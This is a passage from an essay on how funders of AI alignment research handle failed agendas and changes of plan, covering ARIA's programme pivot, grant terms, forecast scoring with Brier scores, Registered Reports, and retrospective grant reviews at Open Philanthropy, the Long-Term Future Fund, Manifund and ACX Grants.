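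Little is known about the teams that prepared bids. ARIA described the first-phase winners only as a handful, and its account of the pivot includes no names, no number of completed bids and no mention of compensation. The first-phase teams had received money for their preparation, up to about £200,000 each if five teams shared it equally. But the second phase was open to everyone, and late applicants to the first phase could meet ARIA's staff but not receive funding. Anyone who bid without a first-phase grant did so at their own expense. ARIA's warning had concerned the quality of the bids, but the bidders lost because ARIA no longer wanted the work.

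Technical Area 3 changed too, though less abruptly. ARIA dropped a planned second call for projects that combine software with physical systems, partly because it had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available and now considered that assumption false. Projects it had already funded would run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. ARIA then turned the area towards cybersecurity and renamed it Technical Area 2, so the present Technical Area 2 has little to do with the cancelled one. Under the current call, ARIA expects teams to work in eight-week sprints, while a separate partner attacks each system to test the claims made about it.

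ARIA therefore cancelled two competitions before making any awards in them and let the existing projects continue. This kept the pivot cheap for the agency and avoided disrupting people who already had grants. It also meant some teams would finish work on applications that were no longer ARIA's main interest.

Changes elsewhere in the programme could make milestones obsolete even for teams whose funding was safe. Under ARIA's original timetable, the Technical Area 2 organisation would approve requirements for some of the Technical Area 1 tools in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in 2027. Once ARIA had cancelled that organisation, the toolmakers could not have met those milestones as written, however good their work.

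### Whether a grantee could do the same

The case shows that a funder can act quickly on evidence that an agenda has been overtaken, at least when its staff have the authority to do so. Dalrymple credited ARIA with backing its programme directors to change direction before they have complete information. He also had much less to lose than a grantee would, because the £18 million stayed in his programme. A researcher who announces that her agenda has been overtaken may have to give the money back.

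ARIA's grantees have less freedom than the director. Under ARIA's standard terms, they need the agency's prior written agreement to change the project. They may not unreasonably refuse a change that ARIA requests, but the terms don't require ARIA to be reasonable in refusing theirs.

The Alignment Project's published terms favour the funder even more. A recipient "may not make any changes" to the funded work, though the two sides can sign a written variation. These terms come from an example agreement for grants funded by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes AISI. The programme's other funders may use different ones.

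| | ARIA | DSIT |
|---|---|---|
| If the recipient wants to change the work | ARIA must agree in writing first | Both sides must sign a variation, and DSIT may add conditions |
| If the funder wants to change the work | The recipient must agree but may not unreasonably refuse | DSIT gives reasonable written notice |
| Normal interval between reviews | Three months | One month |
| Notice for either side to end the grant | 60 days | 30 working days |
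| If the funder ends the grant for its own reasons | ARIA pays unavoidable costs, within limits | DSIT accepts no liability for the recipient's losses |

Under both sets of terms, an unauthorised change to the work is a default, and the funder can suspend or end the grant. A common response to a stalled agenda is to start on something better while still reporting on the old plan. This may be an excellent use of the money, but it breaches the researcher's agreement, which gives her one more reason to keep quiet about the change.

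She may also be in breach if she says nothing about a failing plan. DSIT's recipients must immediately report anything that threatens to interfere with the funded work, and a failed central hypothesis seems to qualify. But DSIT can also treat unsatisfactory progress towards the agreed measures as a default and demand repayment of some or all of the money it has paid. It must first give the recipient a chance to fix any problem that can be fixed, but that doesn't help a researcher whose hypothesis is false. ARIA's terms are more lenient. ARIA can reclaim a whole grant after serious misconduct or if the grant turns out to be an unlawful subsidy, but not simply because the research went badly.

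In practice, DSIT may be more accommodating than its contract. DSIT itself judges whether progress is satisfactory, and the grant manager named in the example is an AISI research lead, who should be able to recognise a good negative result. Signed agreements may differ from the example, which is a blank template with a drafter's comment still in the margin beside the list of defaults.

A researcher who can't get permission to change her agenda can give notice and leave the grant, but this may cost her team money. When ARIA ends a grant for its own reasons, it promises to cover unavoidable costs, such as commitments the team can't cancel. It makes no such general promise to a team that gives notice itself. So a team that knows its agenda has been overtaken may lose less money by waiting for ARIA to notice and end the grant.

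### If targets can move, can anyone miss them?

Flexible milestones may let both researchers and funders avoid accountability for failure. A team could describe each disappointment as a change of direction, and a grant manager who wants the programme to look successful could go along with it. Sobkowicz's impression that almost every final report declares success suggests how easily this might happen. ARIA could make a failure look like a success on paper by using its power to redefine a project's outputs at a quarterly review.

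But fixed milestones don't guarantee accountability either. The lie-detector team met its 90% target while hiding the result that mattered most. A funder can fairly demand that researchers spend the money as agreed, run their tests competently and report what they find. It can enforce all of this while letting them change the target. ARIA, for example, requires an independent check on spending, accurate data, unbiased analysis and records complete enough to reconstruct the project's key decisions. Its staff may also visit to assess progress, which makes it harder to hide a problem between reports.

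Researchers may find the written variation a nuisance, but it preserves the original target and the date on which the two sides changed it. Anyone reading the file later can compare that date with the experimental records and see whether the team asked for a new target when it first had doubts, or only after missing the old one. They can also see whether a team moves its target every quarter, always towards whatever its funder currently favours.

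However, the file is mostly private. ARIA may publish a summary of a grant agreement and of later changes to it, but it treats the team's reports as confidential, so outsiders largely have to trust the two parties that agreed to the change. ARIA was more open about changing its own plans. It published its reasons and kept the original thesis available alongside the new one, so readers can compare what it promised in 2024 with what it now funds.

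## Predictions about an agenda recorded before the work begins

A signed variation shows what a team originally promised and when it changed course, but not how likely the team thought success was. Missing a target is no embarrassment if the team considered it a long shot, but a team that was sure of success has misjudged its own work. To tell these cases apart later, a funder needs recorded predictions, which are dated, checkable forecasts about an agenda that the researcher writes down, with probabilities, before doing the work.

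### What to write down

For each prediction, the researcher states a claim, how probable she thinks it is and the date by which someone can check it. She also names a judge and says how her plans will change after each outcome.

Suppose the lie-detector team begins a three-year agenda in January 2027. It might record these predictions:

| Claim | Probability | Date | Judge | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
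| A detector trained only on factual lies scores above 80% on 500 new test cases about the model's own actions | 35% | 30 June 2027 | A researcher at another lab, who reruns the code | Try a larger model | Stop enlarging the detector and study what it learned |
| A second AI model that only reads the suspect model's written output does at least as well on those cases | 40% | 31 December 2027 | The same researcher | Publish the test cases and end the agenda | Build a tool that others can use |
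| An AI company reports using the detector to test a model before release | 10% | 31 December 2029 | The funder, from the companies' published reports | Find someone to maintain the tool | Ask for no more money to develop it |

The claim about factual lies is the team's central hypothesis. The team includes the comparison with a text-reading model because even a good detector is of little use if a simpler method does the same job. Filling in the last two columns also helps the team check whether a prediction is worth testing. If the team would do the same thing whatever the result, it should find a better question.

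When the detector scores 54% in June, the team is reporting an outcome it had given a 65% chance. The funder read that estimate in January and presumably accepted the risk. The team also recorded its next step in advance, so the funder can see that it isn't changing direction just because another topic has become fashionable.

### A score that rewards honesty

The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score. For one prediction, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all her predictions:

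Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability she gave to event i, and yᵢ is the outcome. Lower scores are better. Someone who is always certain scores 0 if she is always right and 1 if she is always wrong, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

A funder could, for example, pay a researcher $10,000 × (1 − squared error) for a prediction. Suppose she privately believes the event has a 30% chance of happening.

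| What she reports | Pay if it happens | Pay if it doesn't | Average pay, given her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $5,100 | $9,100 | $7,900 |
| 80% | $9,600 | $3,600 | $5,400 |

Exaggerating costs her $2,500 on average. If she believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is zero only when p equals q, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Understating her chances worsens her expected score as much as overstating them by the same amount.

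However, researchers earn more from easy questions. An honest forecast of 99% earns $9,901 on average, so a researcher who chooses her own questions will be tempted to pick near-certain ones, such as whether her team will hold meetings. The funder should help choose the questions, or compare her score with that of someone else who answered the same ones.

The researcher can also influence the outcome she predicts. If she gave the event a 30% chance, she earns $4,000 more when it doesn't happen than when it does. Most researchers have much stronger reasons to want their work to succeed, but a funder shouldn't make the forecast payment large enough to outweigh those reasons.

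### When a higher forecast helps to win the grant

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only if nothing else depends on the forecast. Suppose the funder reads a researcher's forecast before deciding whether to give her a grant that is worth $100,000 to her, and reporting 80% instead of her true estimate of 30% raises her chance of getting the grant by five percentage points. On average, lying gains her $5,000 from the grant and loses her $2,500 in forecast pay, so she is better off lying.

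A smaller exaggeration costs her even less. If every ten points of exaggeration add one percentage point to her chance of the grant, saying 40% instead of 30% gains her an expected $1,000 and costs her $100. The gain is proportional to the exaggeration, but the cost is proportional to its square, so her most profitable answer is 80%. The funder would have to offer up to $100,000 for an accurate forecast, as much as the grant is worth to her, to reduce the most profitable exaggeration to five points.

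These sums assume that she receives her forecast pay even if the funder turns her down. But if it does, she may never do the work, and then nobody can score her prediction. If the funder pays only grantees for their forecasts, and an honest applicant has a 50% chance of a grant, the net gain from lying rises to about $4,000.

The simplest remedy is to ask for the probabilities after the award. Applicants would list the claims they intend to test, and the winners would write down their probabilities once the funder had chosen them. This removes the reason to exaggerate for the current grant. It may create a reason to be too modest, because a grantee who forecasts 20% and succeeds will look impressive when she applies for renewal. The Brier payment discourages this too, and the funder could have a third party keep the forecasts sealed until it has decided on renewal.

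Sealed forecasts can't help a funder choose whom to fund, but the funder can also ask for forecasts from people who have nothing to gain from the grant. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a small trial of outside forecasting. GiveWell, which recommends grants mainly in global health, posted some of its questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and offered $2,250 in prizes for insightful comments. The winners impressed GiveWell and used kinds of information its staff hadn't considered. Outsiders may do worse on alignment research, where much of the relevant evidence is in the team's unpublished experiments.

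A funder could also discount the forecasts of people who have exaggerated before, but it would need a long record. Someone who says 50% when she believes 30% will see about six of every twenty predictions come true. An honest forecaster who said 50% would see six or fewer come true about 6% of the time, so even twenty predictions leave some doubt, and most agendas will produce far fewer.

Asking for updates during the grant would make the forecasts more useful as a warning. Suppose the funder spreads the $10,000 over twelve months and scores the researcher's current forecast each month. She starts at 60%, but after four months she realises that the chance is only 5%. If she doesn't update her forecast for the rest of the year, she loses about $2,000 on average. That gives her some reason to speak up, but it is far less than the $40,000 that the researcher in the earlier example stood to gain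 by hiding a failing agenda.

### Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its own grants

The largest published record of forecasts about grants in this part of philanthropy comes from the funder Open Philanthropy. Its staff began experimenting with numerical predictions in early 2016, according to *Internal Forecasts*. They predicted what grantees would do, across all of the funder's causes, so the results are only indirect evidence about how well alignment researchers could forecast their own work.

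*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) describes how grant investigators record and score their predictions. When they recommend a grant, they can fill in an optional table with a probability, an event and a date. After the grant is approved, the predictions go into a database, and the investigators normally score them as true or false when the grant comes up for renewal. Their predictions covered topics as different as vaccine trials and cage-free commitments for hens. One investigator gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider a grantee's work "very good" after two years. Funders of alignment research often have no better measure of success, so they might copy that question, but they should name the expert in advance.

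By March 2022, the staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and investigators had scored 743 as true or false.

| Probability given | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 17% |
| Above 20%, up to 40% | 133 | 33% |
| Above 40%, up to 60% | 251 | 53% |
| Above 60%, up to 80% | 224 | 67% |
| Above 80%, up to 90% | 41 | 83% |
| Above 90% | 8 | 63% |

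The staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as they predicted. The exception was events they considered more than 90% likely, which happened little more than half the time, but there were only eight of them.

Their Brier score was 0.217, modestly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Slightly more than half of the scored forecasts lay between 40% and 70%, so although the probabilities were reasonable, they did little to separate the grants that would succeed from those that wouldn't. Staff had spent only seconds or minutes on most of the forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the funder's internal guide to forecasting, suspected that they could become calibrated just by knowing the limits of their knowledge, but would need to investigate each question to do better.

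The modest score may still overstate the investigators' accuracy, because they usually scored their own predictions and could give themselves the benefit of the doubt. They could also influence some of the outcomes. For example, one prediction was an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew the grant. The 743 scored predictions also weren't a random sample. Another 487 were overdue, many because staff were waiting for a renewal decision, and investigators had marked 115 as "not assessed", in some cases because the wording was vague or the prediction depended on a condition that was never met. A further 57 had no end date, so nobody could ever have scored them as false.

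The record is also getting old. Open Philanthropy still describes forecasting as useful to its grantmakers, but its page on internal forecasts cites the 2022 review for the forecasts' accuracy. GiveWell has newer figures for its own grants. Its researchers made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and 198 had results by the time of its review. The researchers were slightly too pessimistic about unlikely events and slightly too optimistic about likely ones.

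GiveWell's researchers found that they and their grantees often expected work to finish sooner than it did. They had also predicted the results of analyses that they did not carry out on time. In January 2022, for example, they gave a 60% chance that a water programme's estimated cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but by then they lacked the data to update the estimate. An alignment funder could easily make the same mistake by asking whether a detector will pass a test that nobody has agreed to run.

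GiveWell publishes its forecasts on its grant pages, which could reassure researchers who have bad news to report. A grantee who can see that her funder gave a milestone a 45% chance knows that the funder won't be shocked if she misses it.

### Journals that accept a study before its results

Some scientific journals have gone further and promise researchers their reward, publication, in advance. For a Registered Report, researchers submit their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. If the reviewers think the study can answer a worthwhile question, the journal agrees to publish it whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan and discuss the findings properly. *Practical routes to preregistration* traces the format to the journal *Cortex* in 2013 and reports that more than 300 journals now offer it. As Chambers and Tzavella (2021) explain,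 when journals prefer certain results, a strategic researcher runs many small studies and reports only the most persuasive ones.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest that the format reduces both selective publication and false positives.

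However, the researchers chose their own format, and they may choose Registered Reports for claims they already doubt, which would account for some of the gap. The share of positive results in ordinary papers also varies by field and by how they are counted. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* found that 55.5% of the 1,206 papers that stated a hypothesis reported support for it.

*Registered reports* covers 60 papers on alleged psychic powers, some of which were Registered Reports. In those, 8.4% of 131 tests gave significant results, compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in the other papers. If there are no psychic powers, about 5% of tests should give significant results by chance under the usual standard, and the Registered Reports were much closer to that rate.

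Writing down a plan may not be enough to have this effect. In ordinary preregistration, researchers post their hypotheses and methods online beforehand, but journals still decide whether to publish after seeing the results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. This comparison isn't exactly equivalent to the one by Scheel and her colleagues, because it counted results for all of a study's hypotheses and theirs counted only the first. Still, the contrast suggests that the promise of publication matters more than the written plan. A funder that collects predictions but still rejects researchers with negative results may change very little.

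Committing in advance doesn't seem to make research duller. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes how 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. The raters considered the Registered Reports more rigorous and no less novel or creative.

The Registered Report format is harder to apply to a whole agenda. Researchers using it can make only minor changes to their methods, with the editor's approval, whereas a researcher three years into an agenda should be doing things she couldn't have planned at the start. A funder could still use the format for a single decisive experiment, such as the lie-detector team's test on 500 new cases, and promise in advance to fund the write-up and the next stage whatever the result. The evidence from journals covers what researchers publish, not whether those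 with negative results later abandoned the idea or found it harder to get their next grant.

### Forecasts by alignment researchers

A few alignment researchers have published forecasts about agendas without a funder asking them to. Stephen Casper forecast other people's work. On 5 May 2024, he listed ten things that the AI company Anthropic might do in its next paper on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking down a neural network's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret. He was 99% sure that the paper would have people look at what activated these pieces and judge whether it made sense. He thought it much less likely that Anthropic would show that the tool could compete with other methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour.

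When the paper came out later that month, Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, judged that it had done three of the ten things he had forecast. They were the only three he had considered more likely than not. Yet he concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations. He gave it 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p for each thing it didn't do, where p was the probability he had forecast, and the total was −0.74. The total equals the number of successes minus the sum of his probabilities, so he had expected 3.74 successes on average and counted three.

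A funder could use the same arithmetic to see whether an agenda was beating expectations. But someone other than the researcher would have to make the forecasts, because she could make her agenda look better by predicting 0% for everything. The choice of judge also matters. One reader asked whether Anthropic's experiments in steering a model's behaviour counted as a practical task. Casper accepted them as a proof of concept but not as evidence that the method was competitive, because Anthropic hadn't compared it with the alternatives. He was judging his own forecasts about an agenda he had criticised, and another judge might have been more generous.

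Another reader thought Anthropic could reasonably leave some of the missing tests for later. A market on the forecasting site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, had a deadline that allowed the field another year. It resolved "no" in June 2025, but the field could have made considerable progress without reaching eight of the ten.

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) explained that his team members had each recorded forecasts throughout a project so that hindsight wouldn't mislead them. They were studying a small neural network that guides a mouse through mazes to find cheese, and he invited readers to predict the results before seeing them. The team had found that it could make the mouse ignore the cheese by subtracting a certain pattern from the network's internal activity. Turner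 gave a 60% chance that the same technique would quickly change the values of language models. He cut this to 35% in early March 2023, after similar attempts on the maze network had failed, and raised it to 65% five days later because of new results. By 2024 he considered the general idea correct.

A funder would want dated revisions like these because they show a researcher losing confidence and regaining it as the evidence came in. But Turner judged the outcome himself, and researchers tend to draw attention to the forecasts that came true, so a funder would need to see the whole list. Recording predictions also takes discipline, and Turner admitted forgetting to write one down before one of the project's most striking experiments, in which the team redirected the mouse by changing a single number inside the network.

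John Wentworth has made forecasts about an entire agenda. According to *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth*, a January 2023 episode of the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy, he saw a better than even chance of aligning AI in 10 to 15 years. He later put the probability of a good outcome "definitely below 50%", partly because he had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on its basic concepts and methods. The two forecasts are about slightly different outcomes, so we can't tell exactly how far his confidence fell. Wentworth (2025) acknowledged in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that his plan had not changed much. That may be sensible, because a plan with worse odds can still be the best one available. To judge whether he was right to persist, a funder would need to know what result he would have accepted as a reason to stop.

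## Judging grants after the fact

Recorded predictions are of little use unless someone checks them after the grant ends. In a retrospective evaluation, evaluators look back at a completed grant and judge what the work achieved and whether funding it was a good decision. Alignment funders and their critics have published few of these evaluations, and in those they mostly judge results. But a researcher who abandons a failing agenda at the right moment often has no results to show.

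### Outcome, judgement and response

Suppose a funder gives three teams £240,000 each to spend a year building lie detectors. In month three, every team runs a good test and finds that its detector doesn't work. The funder compares the teams after the grants end.

| Team | Chance of success at the start | When it told the funder | Money left by then | Working detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | End of month 4 | £160,000 | No |
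| B | 35% | End of month 11 | £20,000 | No |
| C | 2% | End of month 4 | £160,000 | No |

An evaluator who looks only at the outcome will give all three teams the same mark. If she asks whether each idea was worth trying, given what people knew at the time, she will mark down Team C but still won't be able to distinguish Team A from Team B. To do that, she has to ask how soon each team responded to the bad news, since the difference is Team B's delay, which cost £140,000.

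A funder that wants to reward a good pivot therefore has to score how the team responded. It also has to score the quality of the team's decisions, or Team C will earn as much credit for a hopeless idea as Team A does for a reasonable one. A team that gave up after a test on 20 cases would look quicker than any of these three, but it would have stopped with too little evidence. The funder can leave the outcome of the abandoned project out of the score.

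Scoring teams on how quickly they respond to a result gives them a reason to put off the decisive test, because no one can fault them for ignoring a result they don't have yet. The evaluator should measure the delay from the date when a competent team would have run the test. The funder can set that date in advance in the first milestone.

Hindsight is harder to deal with. Once an evaluator knows a project failed, the early signs of trouble look more obvious than they were. A funder could show a reviewer only the team's records up to the day of the decision and ask what she would have done, but that takes much more of her time than checking whether the team published anything.

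### How little a run of failures reveals

Outcomes are especially uninformative in hits-based giving, where even the best researchers usually fail. Suppose one researcher has a 10% chance of a major success with each project, and another has a 5% chance. The first is twice as good a bet. If each has a chance p of success per project, and the projects are independent, the chance of no success in n projects is (1 − p)ⁿ. For five projects, that gives:

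0.90⁵ ≈ 59% for the better researcher

0.95⁵ ≈ 77% for the weaker one

So five failures is the most likely record for each researcher. If the funder starts out not knowing which researcher is better and sees one of them fail five times, it should be only 57% confident that she is the weaker one. A success is slightly more informative. The better researcher has a 41% chance of at least one success in five projects and the weaker one has a 23% chance, so a funder that sees at least one should be about 64% confident that it has found the better researcher. It would need to see well over a hundred projects from each to tell them apart reliably. If it dropped everyone after five failures, it would lose 59% of its better researchers.

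Outcomes are more useful for judging the funder. Across 200 independent grants, a 10% success rate produces about 20 successes and a 5% rate about 10, and chance will seldom hide a difference that large.

A funder can learn much more from how researchers respond to failure, because every failed project provides some evidence. Suppose one researcher reports bad results promptly 80% of the time and another 30% of the time. Over five failed projects, the first has a 74% chance of reporting promptly at least four times, and the second has a 3% chance. These figures are invented, and a prompt researcher isn't necessarily a talented one. But a funder could learn something about a researcher's candour from five projects, and almost nothing about her chance of a major success.

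### Why Open Philanthropy gave up detailed reviews

Open Philanthropy originally expected to review each grant in depth and publish the results. By 2018, as Davis explained, its staff had decided that tracking individual grants closely wasn't very informative when so many were long shots. They had also found limited value in the detailed reports that many funders require to prove that grantees spent the money as intended. They settled on light check-ins every six months, after which they recorded "updates, lessons, and impact".

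An update is a development that raises or lowers the funder's expectations of a grant. Staff are usually unsure whether a grantee will meet its objectives, so meeting them generally counts as a positive update. A lesson is a change in the investigator's ideas about how to give well, and Davis expected most grants to produce none. Impact means a major milestone that staff are reasonably confident has made the world better or worse. Releasing a paper or hiring someone doesn't count as impact.

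Even a clear success can be difficult to credit to a grant. Davis's example of impact was campaigns, funded mainly by $3 million from Open Philanthropy, that persuaded more than 200 American companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the pledges would affect around 225 million hens. But some companies had made pledges before the funding began, and Davis acknowledged that much or all of the rest might already have been inevitable by then. It would be harder still to work out what a grant had contributed to the safety of an AI system that somebody else built years later.

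The policy helps researchers with bad news, since it attaches little blame to failing and doesn't require long reports in which they might be tempted to disguise a failure.

But none of the three headings covers how well a grantee handled the failure. Team A's warning in month four and Team B's in month eleven would both be recorded as negative updates. Neither would count as a lesson unless it changed the investigator's ideas about giving. An investigator impressed by Team A could say so in her notes at renewal. If she didn't, and then left, her successor might see only that the detector had failed. Open Philanthropy also planned to prioritise publishing unusually clear or large lessons and impacts, so other funders would probably not hear about Team A's good judgement either.

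Six-monthly calls are also too infrequent to measure a delay of a few weeks. Teams that discover a fatal flaw in month one or month five can all announce it in month six. A funder could fix both problems with little effort by asking, whenever a project changes course, when the team first saw the evidence and what it did next.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's grants, two years later

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is one of the few systematic reviews of the Fund's grants, and was written by an outsider. It covers the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, whose grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere briefly searched Google and the forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee. He contacted hardly anyone, because involving other people would have taken far more resources. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because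 of a perceived conflict of interest, and sorted the other 23 into five categories.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%. He found it intuitively disappointing but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. His table allows a higher estimate. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, even if all six of the grants he could find little about are counted as failures. Without those six, the figure is 65%. The six probably weren't all failures, since he followed up on some of the obscure grants and found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

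Comparing results with expectations is fairer than counting successes, because a grantee with a very difficult project doesn't have to achieve as much. But Sempere's categories describe only results. Someone who tested her idea properly, found in month two that it was wrong, and told the fund so would fall in the same category as someone who did nothing for a year.

He had little material to judge anyone's decisions by. He told a reader afterwards that he had seen the fund's published reasons for each grant but not the applications. He also said that the less successful researchers seemed to have had less well-defined plans, but that he might be rating the plans that way because they hadn't succeeded.

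Sempere wrote an assessment of each grantee but shared that version only with some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. He thought most of the grantees had taken good risks, and that a bad public review could distress them or lead others to treat them poorly. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake could do disproportionate harm to the grantee. He published only two examples. One was a grant of $39,000 to Robert Miles, whose videos about AI alignment had gone from about 20,000 views each to 107,000. The other was a grant of $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow, whose organiser he had asked for permission.

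Both examples were successes. Sempere had good reasons for protecting the people who failed, but protecting them meant that anyone who had failed and behaved well got no public credit for it. The fund's managers might remember such a person when she applied again, but another funder would have no way of knowing how she had behaved.

The fund's managers saw some changes of plan that outsiders couldn't. In *Review of past grants*, Nicolae (2024) criticised a $100,000 grant for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. Almost two years after the grant, Nicolae could find no trace of the game. The manager who led the evaluation replied that the grant looked bad in retrospect, but most early-stage projects like this one fail. Another manager believed the developer had put in the promised hours, and said he would be much more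 inclined to ask for the money back if he learned otherwise.

The second manager also said that grantees often asked him whether they could return their money or use it for something else, because they felt they had underperformed or wanted to stop early. A funder should want to encourage these conversations. But a commenter who had studied the fund in 2022 had found no published assessments of its grants, so outsiders couldn't tell how often grantees had made such requests or how they had fared when they next applied. The fund had commissioned some retrospective evaluation, but the manager was unhappy with the results and hoped to find a better approach.

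The cost of evaluation was part of the problem. One participant thought it reasonable to spend 2–8% of the fund's budget on evaluation. On an average grant of about $40,000, that is $800 to $3,200, which might pay someone to read the final report and look for publications, but not to reconstruct when a researcher first had doubts. If the fund had evaluated one grant in ten, chosen at random, the same budget would have provided $8,000 to $32,000 for each evaluation, and every grantee would have known that an evaluator might examine her decisions closely. Another participant suggested a cheaper version, in which all grantees would fill in a short form about their results and someone would audit a random sample.

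Giving What We Can, which advises donors, evaluated the fund in 2023. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed a new evaluation among the organisation's next priorities, but the fund closed in 2026. *Closing the LTFF* described the fund's record as mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement, which was one reason to give its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, a new name. That is fair to donors, but a grantee can lose credit for an honest pivot if only a former manager remembers it. The new fund plans quarterly reports, which EA Funds has promised will include an impact assessment and some accounts of individual grants. If those accounts cover only what the new fund chose to support and why, they won't show how grantees dealt with failure.

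### Manifund's best and worst fits

Manifund has been more willing to discuss named grants. In *What makes a good "regrant"?* (spring 2025), Richardson reviewed three AI safety grants he liked and three that seemed less suitable for Manifund's programme. He had recently joined its staff and described his judgements as low-confidence.

One of his favourites was a set of grants totalling $143,200 to the team that became Timaeus, a research organisation. The team wanted to explore developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Richardson wrote that success meant finding out whether this was a viable agenda, rather than producing seminal research. By that standard, the team could have succeeded by showing that the agenda wasn't worth pursuing. However, Richardson believed the agenda had turned out to be viable, so we don't know whether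 Manifund would have celebrated a well-supported negative result. He also admitted that he was poorly placed to judge the agenda's prospects.

He came closer to separating a decision from its result with a grant for a survey of AI safety research. The survey's 2024 edition got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous one, a little worse than he had hoped, but he said he would have endorsed the grant even if he had known this in advance. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors who paid for it, was less sure that it had been a particularly good grant.

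The three poor fits were grants of $100,000 to $250,000 to more established organisations. Richardson mostly objected to the choice of grant rather than to what the recipients did afterwards. For example, one regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, had given $250,000 to a project at the organisation he directed. Richardson's main point was that donors who wanted to support Hendrycks's own organisation could give to it directly. Hendrycks disputed the grant's inclusion because the resulting website was only a couple of weeks old, and suggested that Manifund look at an earlier grant of his that had had time to produce results. His complaint would be decisive against a judgement of the website's impact, but it has less force against Richardson's main point.

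By 2026, Manifund was relying much more on outcomes. It argued that a few successes could prove the value of the whole programme. Its leading example was again Timaeus, which had merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. Manifund estimated that if its early grants had been shares in a company, they would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting in total.

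This is a reasonable way to judge a hits-based portfolio if the hits are real. But the estimate measures how much money a later funder gave, and Coefficient Giving could be wrong about Resolution. Researchers also get no credit for stopping, because funders don't make large follow-on grants to an agenda that the researchers have just shown to be useless. Neuronpedia's pivot from a game to research tools made Manifund's list of top hits because the tools became popular. If the tools had failed, the pivot would not have made the list, even if the team had dropped the game for equally good reasons.

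### A grant programme that records changes of plan

The blogger Scott Alexander runs a grant programme that covers many fields, including AI safety, and publishes what grantees tell him about their progress. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) includes several pivots that would have counted as failures if judged by the original goals.

One researcher studying how the brain represents the reliability of information found that the work was harder than expected and would need more money than Alexander could realistically provide. He moved to another project and returned the grant. Alexander reported this in two sentences and said he appreciated the researcher's honesty. His report is a good model for a public record because it includes the reason for stopping, what happened to the money and the funder's opinion of the decision. It leaves out how quickly the researcher stopped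 and whether his candour would help him win another grant.

Another team had set out to build software for checking the designs of clinical trials. It made its method about ten million times more efficient and showed the method to drug regulators in the United States and Europe. After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, the team concluded that advanced AI might arrive sooner than it had thought, and switched to AI safety. It later judged that by 2030 AI was on track to take over the kind of software it had planned. Alexander wrote that his programme almost always approves of moving into AI safety, though he still wondered what the original project might have achieved.

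This team seems to have had good reasons, but a funder that approves of nearly every switch to a particular subject isn't really evaluating the decision to switch. Researchers could learn from its approvals which subject to choose next, but not how much evidence they should have before leaving their current one.

Another weakness of the updates is that they rely on the grantees' own accounts, and several grantees sent nothing. Alexander also struggled to say what counted as success. For example, one grant supported a campaign for a new voting system in Seattle. The campaign lost, but the city council had proposed another reform to compete with it, and that reform unexpectedly passed.

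### The argument over written criteria

A funder that wants to reward good decisions has to tell researchers what it considers a good decision. In June 2025, the head of a Washington advocacy group complained that major AI safety funders had no formal system for doing this. His evidence came mainly from AI policy, and he had a stake in the issue because Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund had all turned his group down. But he published the full text of one rejection and the main email from another, and neither contained a score or a benchmark.

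He had worked on public grants for homelessness services, where panels awarded points against a published list. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. He wanted AI safety funders to write similar lists but remain free to overrule the total if they explained why. Otherwise, he argued, grantmakers would tend to favour whatever felt familiar, and applicants couldn't know what to aim for.

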